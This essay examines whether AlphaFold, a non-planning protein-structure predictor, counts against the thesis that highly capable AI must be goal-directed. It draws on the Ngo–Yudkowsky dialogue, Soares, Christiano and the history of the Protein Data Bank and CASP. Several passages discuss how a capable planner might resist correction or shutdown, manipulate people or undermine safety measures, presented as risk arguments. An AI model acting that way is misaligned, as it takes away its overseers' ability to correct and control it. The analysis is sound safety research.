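# AlphaFold and the people behind it: does human direction explain how AI without goals succeeds in science?

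## What is the thesis, and why does AlphaFold seem to contradict it?

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence do what its makers intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about how capability and goals are related. Some theorists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that good enough thinking has to include planning toward outcomes. AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, seems to contradict this claim because it predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method, yet appears to plan nothing. A defender of the claim can answer that people did the planning when they chose the problem and prepared the data the program learned from.

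### Choosing by outcomes

A cat can catch a mouse whether it starts on top of a wall or under a table, and whichever way the mouse bolts. The movements that succeed in one hunt would fail in the next, so the natural explanation is that something in the cat selects movements by where they lead. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this example in a written dialogue in September 2021, in which Yudkowsky described the whole cat as a "baby consequentialist".

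Consequentialist cognition is thinking that chooses actions or plans by their predicted outcomes. Scott Alexander notes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the term is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes a thinker that forecasts what would follow from each option, has a preference among those outcomes, and outputs the option whose outcome it prefers. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Oxford goes to the airport because she predicts that going will get her there and staying at home will not. Because forecasts are uncertain, a consistent planner needs to give each outcome a numerical score rather than just rank them.

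The ability can be narrow or broad. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is a consequentialist only about the board. People cross from one domain to another, which Arbital illustrates with a chain from a good chess move to prize money, to a rented car, to milk from the supermarket.

Some systems get a similar effect without forecasting. A rat that has learned a maze may repeat the turns that led to food before, which works as long as the maze doesn't change. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. Yudkowsky thought that much of the cat's skill is of this kind, learned through many small adjustments after missed mice, which is one reason nobody can identify the planning part of a cat's brain with much confidence.

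### The thesis and what hangs on it

The consequentialism thesis is that sufficiently capable cognition has to involve consequentialist cognition. In his most abstract statement of it, Yudkowsky describes hard problems as searches. Let *x* be something a thinker could produce, such as a movement, a plan or a design. Let *f*(*x*) be the result in the world, and let *S* be a function that scores results. The problem is to find an *x* for which *S*(*f*(*x*)) is high. For the cat, *x* is a pattern of signals to the muscles, *f* covers the physics of the garden and the mouse's reactions, and *S* is high when the cat gets the mouse.

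All the difficulty sits in *f*. A simple goal can demand very complicated behaviour, because the route to it runs through a complicated world. One could try to do without the search by writing down in advance what to do in every situation, but Yudkowsky's answer was that a rulebook that really worked would need an unmanageable number of rules to follow all the twists of reality. Something that models the situation and searches for itself is far more compact. He therefore expects that training a machine hard enough on hard problems will tend to produce the search, whether or not anyone asked for it. (He offered this as an expectation about what present methods would find first, and added that his model of intelligence strictly rules out very little.)

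*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a short dialogue based on a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies the idea to curing cancer. Nearly all possible plans would fail, and there are too many for anyone to search through for the exceptions. Finding one that works is the hard part, so on this view it makes little difference whether the same system then carries the plan out or prints it for somebody else.

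In their more popular writing, the defenders put the claim in terms of wanting. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. By wanting they mean a pattern of behaviour, which need not involve any feeling. The AI steers toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. Soares told the podcast host Jim Rutt, in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, that a machine wants things in roughly the sense that a submarine swims. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, defended its queen strongly, so an observer who said that it wanted to keep the queen would have predicted its moves well.

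The thesis matters because if high capability always comes with planning, a very capable AI is hard to keep harmless. A good planner finds routes to its outcome that its makers never thought of, and if they block one route, the next best is often similar. Staying switched on and keeping its objective unchanged help it reach almost any outcome, so a capable planner has a reason to resist correction even if nobody gave it anything like a survival instinct. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

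An obvious solution would be to build a very capable system that does not plan. Such a system would be a tool rather than an agent. An agent keeps choosing actions to reach an outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear. A tool returns an output for an input and leaves the choice of aims and actions to its user. Tools have a good record. Alexander recalls that in 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculated that a machine able to beat the best human chess players might also be clever enough to give up chess for philosophy. Chess engines passed the best humans long ago, and they still only play chess.

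Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the record can continue. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also on the site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a screwdriver stops turning when its owner puts it down, but that the more passive an AI is, the less useful it will be. Ngo, commenting on the cancer dialogue, was not persuaded. He granted that people need a good deal of agency to do medical research, but argued that machines beat people so easily at chess because evolution did not build people for abstract thought. He saw no clear reason why a system less agentic than a human could not also beat people at curing cancer.

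A single good example could seriously weaken the thesis. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised in January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler, a long-standing advocate of AI as a set of services, argues that he needs to show only that some capable systems can remain bounded and steerable, because his opponents' case depends on dangerous autonomous agency emerging in every sufficiently capable AI.

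But a tool isn't necessarily a counterexample. A chess engine is a tool by the definition above, since it returns a move for a position and its user decides what to do with it. Yet it chooses that move by looking ahead to where moves lead. A system would challenge the thesis if it did something very hard without selecting by consequences even within its own small domain.

### Proteins, and what AlphaFold does with them

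Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can do and which other molecules it can attach to, so a biologist who wants to understand a disease or design a drug often needs to know it.

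Protein sequences are easy to obtain because researchers can read them from genes, but structures are much harder to determine. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that a single structure takes months to years of painstaking laboratory work. At the time, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that even for human proteins, decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in the sequences.

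Sansom's *Changing the game in protein structure prediction* explains that predicting a structure means working out the molecule's overall shape, and the position of each of its atoms, from its sequence alone. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the program famous, takes in the sequence of one protein and a set of related sequences, mostly from other species, lined up so that corresponding positions can be compared. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, along with a score for how far the user should trust the prediction. It computes these with a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings DeepMind's training procedure adjusted on proteins of known structure.

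The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually clean because it comes from a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. As *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes it, the organisers hand out protein sequences, the entrants predict the structures while experimenters determine the real ones, and independent assessors compare the two. Accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and entrants still could not accurately predict the hardest structures.

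In the 2020 test, AlphaFold 2 competed with more than a hundred other groups (Nielsen 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*). Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, measured over the best-fitting 95 per cent of the chain. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. The organisers ranked the groups by adding up their scores across the test proteins, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives totals of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the team in second place.

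Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Outeiral (2026), who writes about computational biology, still ranked AlphaFold 2 as the field's most significant advance this century.

### A counterexample, and an answer to it

AlphaFold did what a whole scientific field had failed to do for decades, yet it is hard to say what its *x* would be in the search problem. It outputs a list of coordinates. It does not select them for what will happen once somebody reads them, and its calculation includes no score over states of the world. It also chooses no actions and does not track outcomes in the world, so if a laboratory throws the prediction away, or an operator cuts the power halfway through, nothing in the program works around the obstacle.

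AlphaFold resembles the cat only superficially. A defender might point out that it returns an accurate structure for one protein after another, so the starting point varies and the end stays the same. But the cat's movements bring about the catch, whereas AlphaFold's predictions have no effect on a protein's shape. Training did select the network for success, as past rewards selected the rat's turns in the maze, but this doesn't help the defender much, because success meant agreement with a structure that somebody had already determined. The network therefore learned to describe molecules. Even if it does something like a search over possible shapes, it would be searching for the right description of a molecule, without forecasting what any action would lead to.

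Yudkowsky's own account of the cat allows for systems like AlphaFold, which looks much more like the cat's visual cortex than like the whole cat. He thought it plausible that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises the mouse, does little or no searching for ways to catch it. It identifies what is there, and other parts of the animal use that information to pounce.

This suggests asking what else made up the larger system that AlphaFold was part of. A pipeline is everything that turns a scientific aim into a result: the choice of problem, the data, the benchmark, the design and training of the model, and the use of its output. A component is one part of a pipeline, here usually the trained network.

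According to the human-pipeline reply, AlphaFold is not a counterexample to the thesis, because people did the goal-directed part of the work. They chose the problem, collected the data, set the benchmark and designed the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. The network carried out one step of their plan.

There is good historical evidence for this account. In *Starting at Go*, an essay for a medical prize that honoured AlphaFold, Rothman (2023) writes that the achievement was built on decades of experimental work on protein structures, though he also calls the effect of adding DeepMind's machine learning "explosive". Soares drew on similar facts when Rutt suggested that AlphaFold was a sign that something well short of superintelligence might solve the alignment problem. He answered that protein folding is a crisp problem, since people can check a solution,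 at some expense, and had a large stock of solved cases for a machine to learn from. He said they have neither advantage with alignment.

It is less clear whether the reply rescues the thesis or amounts to a concession. The thesis may survive if hard results always need a planner. Biologists and engineers would then have filled that role for AlphaFold, and a machine working without them would have to do the planning itself. But a component with no goals solved the step that had defeated people for half a century. If people can generally supply the aims and hand hard steps to such components, then great capability is available without building a machine that plans, which the thesis seemed to rule out.

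## Where does the reply come from, and which claim does it defend?

According to the human-pipeline reply, people do the planning. This can help the consequentialism thesis only if the thesis allows the planner to be separate from the capable machine, and whether it does depends on how one reads it.

The part claim is that every highly capable component must itself be consequentialist. If so, AlphaFold's trained network would have to select its outputs by their consequences, whatever people did elsewhere in the pipeline. The whole claim, which is weaker, is that a pipeline that achieves a hard result must contain consequentialist cognition somewhere, in a machine or in a person. AlphaFold's pipeline seems to meet this condition easily, since it included many scientists and engineers who made plans. The replacement claim is that an AI that takes over the people's share of the work must be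 consequentialist, but no such AI was involved in AlphaFold.

Anyone who answers the AlphaFold objection by pointing to the people behind the system has therefore given up the part claim. Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics did not use these three labels, but their arguments commit them more strongly to some of the claims than to others.

### Theorems and collider data

The richest source is the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who typed it in two sessions on 5 and 8 September 2021 with Soares as moderator. (Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one point in it as his main argument, because he had mostly talked about whatever Ngo doubted.)

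Ngo thought AIs could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. He thought human agency owed a lot to human circumstances. Genes pass on little knowledge, so every child has to learn nearly everything afresh, and our ancestors spent their days surviving rather than solving maths problems. Neural networks develop under different conditions. Yudkowsky accepted both facts about humans but still expected understanding and agency to be closely linked in machines. He gave the analogy of a system that learns to drive only red cars but turns out to be able to drive blue ones too.

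Ngo's first test case was an AI that learns to prove mathematical theorems, perhaps with a second system setting the problems. He expected that it could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said somebody might build a different kind of mathematician that worked more like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he regarded as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. But it would need an outer framework to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In AlphaZero, a network suggests promising moves and a separate procedure follows them several moves ahead.

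He then conceded that the outer framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, and that a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build.

This has the same structure as the human-pipeline reply, with a capable part and something else that directs it. It supports the whole claim and counts against the part claim. But here software gives the direction, and nothing in the passage requires a person. The framework would be a consequentialist only about proofs, much as a chess program is one only about the board.

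Ngo next proposed scientific problems. Yudkowsky thought these were much harder, and together they came up with three reasons. People have to understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires a model of the world. And under many views of what science is, it has to design experiments. To do that, it must search for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between hypotheses, which is consequentialist cognition by the ordinary definition.

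Ngo replied that it matters where the observations come from. Video and sound from a body that the AI steers are very different from a file of recent results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that looking over data from a collider the AI "neither built nor ran" was a structural step down from doing science, and that such an AI might be more dangerous than one that did only mathematics but less dangerous than an active scientist. But he added that training might still produce an active scientist by accident, if that happened to be a simple internal solution. He also knew of no pivotal act, his term for a deed big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, that needed only this ability.

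AlphaFold is similar to the AI in this example. It learned from structures that experimenters had measured, and it never had to decide which protein to study next. This passage is the closest the dialogue comes to the human-pipeline reply, because people take the steps that the machine skips, such as building the collider and deciding what to look for. The passage also makes the replacement claim more concrete. If the search over consequences begins with designing experiments, then an AI that took over from the experimenters would have to do that search itself.

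Ngo doubted that there was a sharp line here. He thought a system could have a little ability to reason about affecting the world, and that good science needs much less of this ability than running a company does. He imagined an AI that excels at experiments lasting a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing over a month, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered far less than the underlying machinery. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. If Ngo is right, the replacement claim is a matter of degree, and an AI could do a fair amount of the human share of the work with only shallow planning.

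### The visual cortex and the planner

Ngo opened the second session's main argument with the visual cortex. He said it does something impressive, but he would call this pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed at once and remarked that no animal is only a visual cortex. He allowed that regions further along may search for the hypothesis that best explains what the eyes receive, but that is still not a search for ways to catch a mouse.

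He also offered a rough test of whether part of a brain belongs to the consequentialist loop. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes occur all over its brain. To the extent that failed hunts leave the visual cortex unchanged, the visual cortex is not part of the loop. A similar test suggests that AlphaFold is outside such a loop. DeepMind's training procedure adjusted the network when a predicted structure was wrong, but not when a drug project that relied on a prediction failed.

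So Yudkowsky did not hold the part claim, at least for parts that recognise things. He warned against looking for the planner piece by piece, since somebody could inspect every neuron of an animal, find no consequentialism in any of them, and wrongly conclude that the animal has none. The passage supports the whole claim, though its example is a cat rather than a pipeline.

Ngo then tried to extend the concession. If the visual cortex can be non-consequentialist about which objects it recognises, he asked, why couldn't a planning system be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs? Such a system might only write the plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky said that this was like asking for "nonwet water". He held that the work itself is consequentialist, whatever system does it. In his view, a plan is a path through time to some outcome, and would still be one if it came out of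 a time machine that had no thoughts. He also didn't see how having a person merely pass the plan on could help much.

Ngo thought that this conflated reasoning about consequences with choosing outputs for their consequences. A planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would work there, has to do consequentialist reasoning to find the plan. But it does not choose its output in order to bring something about, so Ngo would not call the planner itself a consequentialist. Yudkowsky granted that such a system would be somewhat less dangerous, if anyone managed to build it, but he worried that it is only a small step from the dangerous kind. Someone could enter the actual world as its hypothetical situation, and it would then be planning for the real world without any change inside it.

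In notes he wrote after the session, Soares summarized Yudkowsky's point: the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition. He added that an AI and a human who keep replanning together as events unfold also count as a plan in this sense. This is nearly the whole claim, because it does not matter which of them plans.

But the remark about the work supports the human-pipeline reply less than it first seems to. It implies that a planning machine would be worrying even if people had set its goal and would carry out its plan. On this view, AlphaFold is harmless only because it outputs a list of coordinates rather than a plan, and it would be equally harmless if a machine had chosen the problem and collected the data.

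### Counting a tool and its user as one system

The question of where the goals are came up a year later in an argument about whether superhuman AI threatens human existence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed what she saw as holes in the usual case that it does. The first premise of that case, as she set it out, is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. In a reply that same year, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein defined a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective comes about, regardless of what goes on inside it.

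An oracle, a system that only gives answers or suggestions, may fail this test because it does not ensure anything by itself. But if people act on its suggestions, they and the oracle together can bring about the objective. Jenner and Treutlein say that this combined system is goal-directed and that they mean their argument to apply to it.

They also argue from difficulty. Driving a car requires no unusual steps. But if all of humanity is currently unable to achieve some objective, a system that reliably achieves it must find a new route almost by definition, and they expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. AlphaFold did find a new way to predict protein structures, which nobody could do reliably before, but its route was a calculation that ended in coordinates. The argument looks stronger for their own example, preventing all diseases, because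 a correct prediction would be only one of very many steps.

One commenter pointed out that a person and a machine together can pursue the person's goals only if the person controls the machine. Control is hardly an issue with AlphaFold, but the two sides are arguing about whether a person would control a more powerful system.

*Implicit consequentialism*, a short piece on AI control, imagines an ideal machine whose every action matches the instruction its user would have given. The machine is a consequentialist whenever its user is, but it adds no goals of its own, because all of its consequentialism "flows through the user's head". This is the idea behind the human-pipeline reply in a pure form. It does not fit AlphaFold perfectly, because although people may have supplied the aims, nobody at DeepMind could have told AlphaFold where the atoms go. The piece also warns that a real machine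 of this kind might be optimising for something internally.

### Long tasks and wanting

The best support for the replacement claim comes from Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

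By wanting, Soares means only behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects run into surprises, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would seldom reach its original target. So a system that succeeds at long projects has to keep returning to its target. Soares finds this connection almost tautological, and says that success at such tasks without more wanting would be a contradiction or at least extremely surprising.

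He also claims, with less argument, that the system might not want what its trainers intended. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control to avoid having children.

None of this applies directly to AlphaFold, since nothing disrupts its calculation. But people spent half a century trying to solve structure prediction and met many obstacles, and those who kept at it wanted the answer in every sense of the word. If Soares is right, an AI that ran such an effort by itself would have to be just as persistent.

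Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" If somebody keeps asking and acts on the answers, X will come about despite all sorts of obstacles, so by the post's definition the system wants X. But the user could ask about Y instead, and might find the system just as helpful. The arguments for danger depend on a want that users cannot replace by changing the question, and that would lead the system to undermine their tests and safety measures. Christiano thought much of the post's persuasiveness came from switching between these two senses of wanting. He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he attributed this to training that rewards a system across many different situations, not particularly to the length of its tasks.

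A reader defended Soares by quoting an earlier comment in which he argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anybody to write out a full plan in advance. A plan for a series of biological experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and some branches would need instructions for rethinking the subject after a surprise. Keeping a reasoner running is much more compact, he argued, just as a chess engine has to see each reply before it moves. Other readers answered that people can simply ask the system again after every surprise.

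That answer seems sound, but it assumes that somebody is still there to ask. This is true of a human-directed pipeline, whereas the replacement claim is about what happens when the person leaves. The AI would then have to notice the surprise and return to the goal itself, so it would want the result in Soares's sense. Christiano's objection still matters, because it leaves open whether people could set that want and change it later. The replacement claim could therefore be true without implying that the AI would resist correction. A later, otherwise critical reviewer of Soares's post accepted that long-range autonomy and goal-seeking come together, and listed keeping humans in the loop as one way to avoid building both.

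### Who makes the reply about AlphaFold?

AlphaFold came up near the end of the second session of the 2021 dialogue. Shortly before, Ngo had suggested that people's ability to fill in the gaps might help less general AIs achieve much more. So in this conversation, the observation behind the human-pipeline reply came from Ngo, the critic of the thesis, who offered it as a reason for hope. Yudkowsky did not take it up.

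Ngo then asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a lot. If designing molecular machines involved no challenges different in kind from protein folding, he said, people could maybe do it with an AlphaFold 3 as safe as AlphaFold 2. (AlphaFold 3 was hypothetical at the time. DeepMind has since produced a program of that name, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules.) He did not believe the challenges were alike, but he considered it one of the more plausible miracles one could name in advance that training might assemble a capable nanoengineer out of a vast number of shallow patterns. Soares takes a similar line in his notes. He imagines Ngo citing AlphaFold as evidence that planners are unnecessary, and answers that systems made of shallow patterns will not be enough either to save the world or to destroy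 it.

This defence sets a higher standard for "sufficiently capable" and doesn't rely on human direction. AlphaFold falls below that standard, so something like the part claim can still hold for deeper problems. But the defender then needs a way to tell deep problems from shallow ones before a machine has solved them, and many people would have called protein folding deep.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* describes another explanation, from Yudkowsky. He argues that because proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found sequences that do so, the problem must have a structure that machine learning could exploit, given enough data and computing power. On this explanation too, AlphaFold succeeded because of the nature of the problem rather than the people who posed it.

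Writers on AI in science describe the human share much more directly. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, divide research into an easy problem and a hard one, and use protein structure to illustrate the easy one. A scientist specifies the input (a sequence), the output (a structure) and a way to score the answer, such as the average distance between where the program puts each amino acid and where it should be. Then someone finds or collects a large set of known cases and applies machine learning. They call the problem easy because of its form, and grant that solving it may take a great deal of engineering. The hard problem is coming up with the problem in the first place. Human scientists do this repeatedly, because they often realise they have been solving the wrong problem, whereas the designers of most AI systems do it once, in advance.

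King (2026) gives a similar list in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. A predictive model such as AlphaFold generally receives a problem that humans defined, training data that they selected and an external measure of success. King concludes that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy.

But neither work says that the human share consisted of consequentialist cognition, or that a machine would need goals to take it over. Battleday and Gershman mainly find that machines lack the ability to revise concepts. In one of their examples, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier could balance the weights on the two sides of a reaction only after he started treating air as something that takes part in chemical reactions. That looks like finding a better description of the world, which is closer to what the cat's visual cortex does than to the pounce.

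The full reply about AlphaFold combines points from these scientists and the alignment theorists, none of whom makes all of it. Battleday and Gershman, and separately King, describe what people contribute. Yudkowsky distinguishes the visual cortex from the cat, Jenner and Treutlein treat a tool and its users as one system, and Soares says what he expects would follow if the people left. The reply also needs a premise that none of them argues for, which is that people were selecting actions by their predicted outcomes when they chose the protein problem, gathered the structures and set up the test. If much of that work was instead curiosity, habit or better description, then AlphaFold's success owed less to planning than the reply implies.

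## What had people done before AlphaFold was trained?

By the time DeepMind began work on AlphaFold, people had studied protein structure for more than half a century. They had turned a question about living cells into a precise prediction problem, built a public archive of solved structures and set up a fair test. In the human-pipeline reply, this work counts as planning. A lot of it was planned, but hardly anyone involved was planning for a program like AlphaFold.

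### From folding to final shape

Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues took ribonuclease A, an enzyme that cuts up RNA, and broke the chemical links that held its folded chain in place. When they let the links form again, the chain returned to its working shape with nothing to guide it. As *Folding by Numbers* puts it, the folding instructions for this enzyme are in its amino acid sequence.

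If a protein's sequence is enough to determine its shape, a good calculation should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Sosnick, who co-supervised Jumper's doctorate, calls predicting a structure from sequence alone Anfinsen's grand challenge in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper*. Nobody could meet the challenge by trying every shape. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3<sup>100</sup> possible shapes, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Yet real proteins do fold, a puzzle that biologists call Levinthal's paradox.

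*Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* describes how Dill and coworkers divided the question of how a protein folds into three: which forces favour the final shape, what path the chain takes to reach it so quickly, and what the final shape is for a given sequence. A complete physical theory might answer all three. But someone can answer the last one without the other two, for example by finding a similar protein whose structure is already in the archive and copying its shape.

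Predictors came to rely heavily on this shortcut. In 2014, *Achievements and challenges in structural bioinformatics and computational biophysics* still listed predicting structure from sequence alone as the field's biggest unsolved challenge, and attributed progress more to existing structures than to first principles.

Narrowing the question made it much better suited to machine learning, because the answer is a list of coordinates that anyone can compare with an experiment. But it left out how proteins reach their structures. *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* (2026) says that AI has largely dealt with predicting structures, and that researchers are now turning to the folding process, which they still do not understand in detail. The narrower question also kept Anfinsen's simplifying assumption that each sequence has one folded, working shape. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues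 (2025) point out in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that many proteins switch between several shapes and that parts of others have no fixed shape.

Anfinsen was trying to find out where a protein's shape comes from, and he could not have had a neural network in mind. His discovery about molecules later made it reasonable to try to predict protein shapes.

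### The archive

At first, measuring a protein's structure took decades. Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in 1936 and determined its structure in 1959. He used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern.

Once several laboratories had structures, they had to post boxes of punched cards or magnetic tape to see each other's. Producers and users of the data met informally through the 1960s to discuss sharing it. In June 1971, at a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to host an archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He flew straight to England to arrange a partnership with Olga Kennard, who already ran an archive for small molecules. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened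 that October with seven structures, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014).

It was not purely luck that the data turned out to be useful for prediction, which was already among the reasons for having such an archive. Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020) write in *The data universe of structural biology* that people recognised in the 1960s how useful shared structures could be for prediction. This is partly a founder's recollection, since Helen Berman helped Hamilton set up the PDB, but she and her co-authors also cite a 1968 paper by Cyrus Levinthal.

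The people who filled the archive mostly had other motives. Depositing structures was voluntary at first, and Tom Koetzle, who took over the PDB after Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed. Berman and Burley recall in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that those who sent in structures wanted to make sure their data would never be lost, to have somebody else check them for serious errors, or to share them for the public good.

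Not everyone was so willing to deposit their data, and in the 1980s some crystallographers began to campaign for a rule requiring it. Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that recommended deposit but let researchers delay the release of their data. Virtually all the relevant journals eventually refused to publish a structure unless the researchers had deposited it. In the early 1990s the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), became the first funder to impose a similar requirement. The campaigners argued that science loses valuable data when researchers keep them to themselves, an argument that didn't depend on anyone trying to predict structures.

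Crystallographers also wanted a full archive for their own work. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a molecule, and researchers can often fill the gap by starting from the structure of a similar protein. Berman and Burley report that more than 90 per cent of new crystal structures now depend on an earlier measured or predicted structure.

The Protein Structure Initiative, which NIGMS launched around 2000, did collect structures according to a general plan. It set out to determine every distinct shape that proteins take, which would help anyone who predicts structures from their resemblance to known ones. *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* credits this and similar projects with greatly speeding up deposits. In 2011, researchers added 9,250 structures, more than in the archive's first 25 years.

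The PDB reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. It held more than 160,000 in May 2020 and, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, over 180,000 in late 2021, so it held about 170,000 when AlphaFold 2 was tested. These covered considerably fewer different proteins, because researchers return to the ones that interest them. The archive now has more than 700 structures of a single HIV enzyme, many with a trial drug attached. Someone funding this work only to train a network would probably not have paid for so many structures of the same protein.

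The total cost of this work is uncertain. Berman and Burley estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, assuming an average of roughly $100,000 each. In slides for an earlier workshop, Berman put the cost of replacing one entry anywhere from $50,000 to over $250,000. By comparison, checking and storing a new structure costs the archive's American centre about $420. At $100,000 each, the structures available in 2020 would cost about $17 billion to replace. Many funders had already paid for them, for many different reasons, so no government or company had to decide whether a training set for AlphaFold was worth $17 billion.

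AlphaFold also needed protein sequences, which are stored in separate archives. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* lists two of them: GenBank, which dates from 1982 and has 2.6 billion genetic sequences, and UniProtKB for proteins. Sequences contain some information about a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other. Researchers can therefore compare versions of a protein from many species to work out which parts lie close together, even if they are far apart along the chain. Biologists who sequenced genes were generally trying to understand organisms and diseases, and most had no interest in using the sequences to work out protein shapes.

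*PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, by staff of the archive's European branch, states that AlphaFold would not have been possible without the PDB's structures. The staff have an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute, because DeepMind trained the network to predict those structures. Newer and more general systems also rely on the archives. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

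### A test with secret answers

A method can look good on structures that its makers have already seen, because they may have adjusted it, knowingly or not, until it gave the right answers. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994 to prevent this. The standard of prediction was low at the time. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include both founders, write that the main question in the early rounds was whether the methods were any use at all.

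CASP depends on experimenters who are about to solve a protein's structure and let the organisers publish its sequence as a target. They must not reveal the structure in a paper, at a conference or through the PDB until the prediction period ends. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* records that experimenters supplied 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds. They were already working on these proteins, and the organisers offer them co-authorship of a paper in return for the targets. The independent assessors may not compete in the part they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly.

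The main measure of accuracy is the global distance test, or GDT. The University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions* describes it as the percentage of alpha-carbons that lie within a threshold distance of the experimental structure. (Each amino acid has one alpha-carbon, which is part of the protein's backbone.) In practice, the usual version averages four such percentages. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and then calculates

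GDT = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

where P<sub>1</sub> is the percentage of alpha-carbons within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P<sub>2</sub> the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The score runs from 0 to 100.

Suppose a protein has only ten amino acids, and a prediction misplaces them by 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.7, 3.5, 6.2 and 15 ångströms. Four are within 1 ångström, six within 2, eight within 4 and nine within 8, so the GDT score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4, or 67.5. If the last amino acid were 50 ångströms out, the average error would double from about 3.3 ångströms to 6.8, but the GDT score would stay the same. A prediction can therefore score well if it gets most of the protein right but puts one loose end in the wrong place. The score reflects a human judgement about what makes a prediction good, and researchers used it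 for twenty-five years to decide what to improve.

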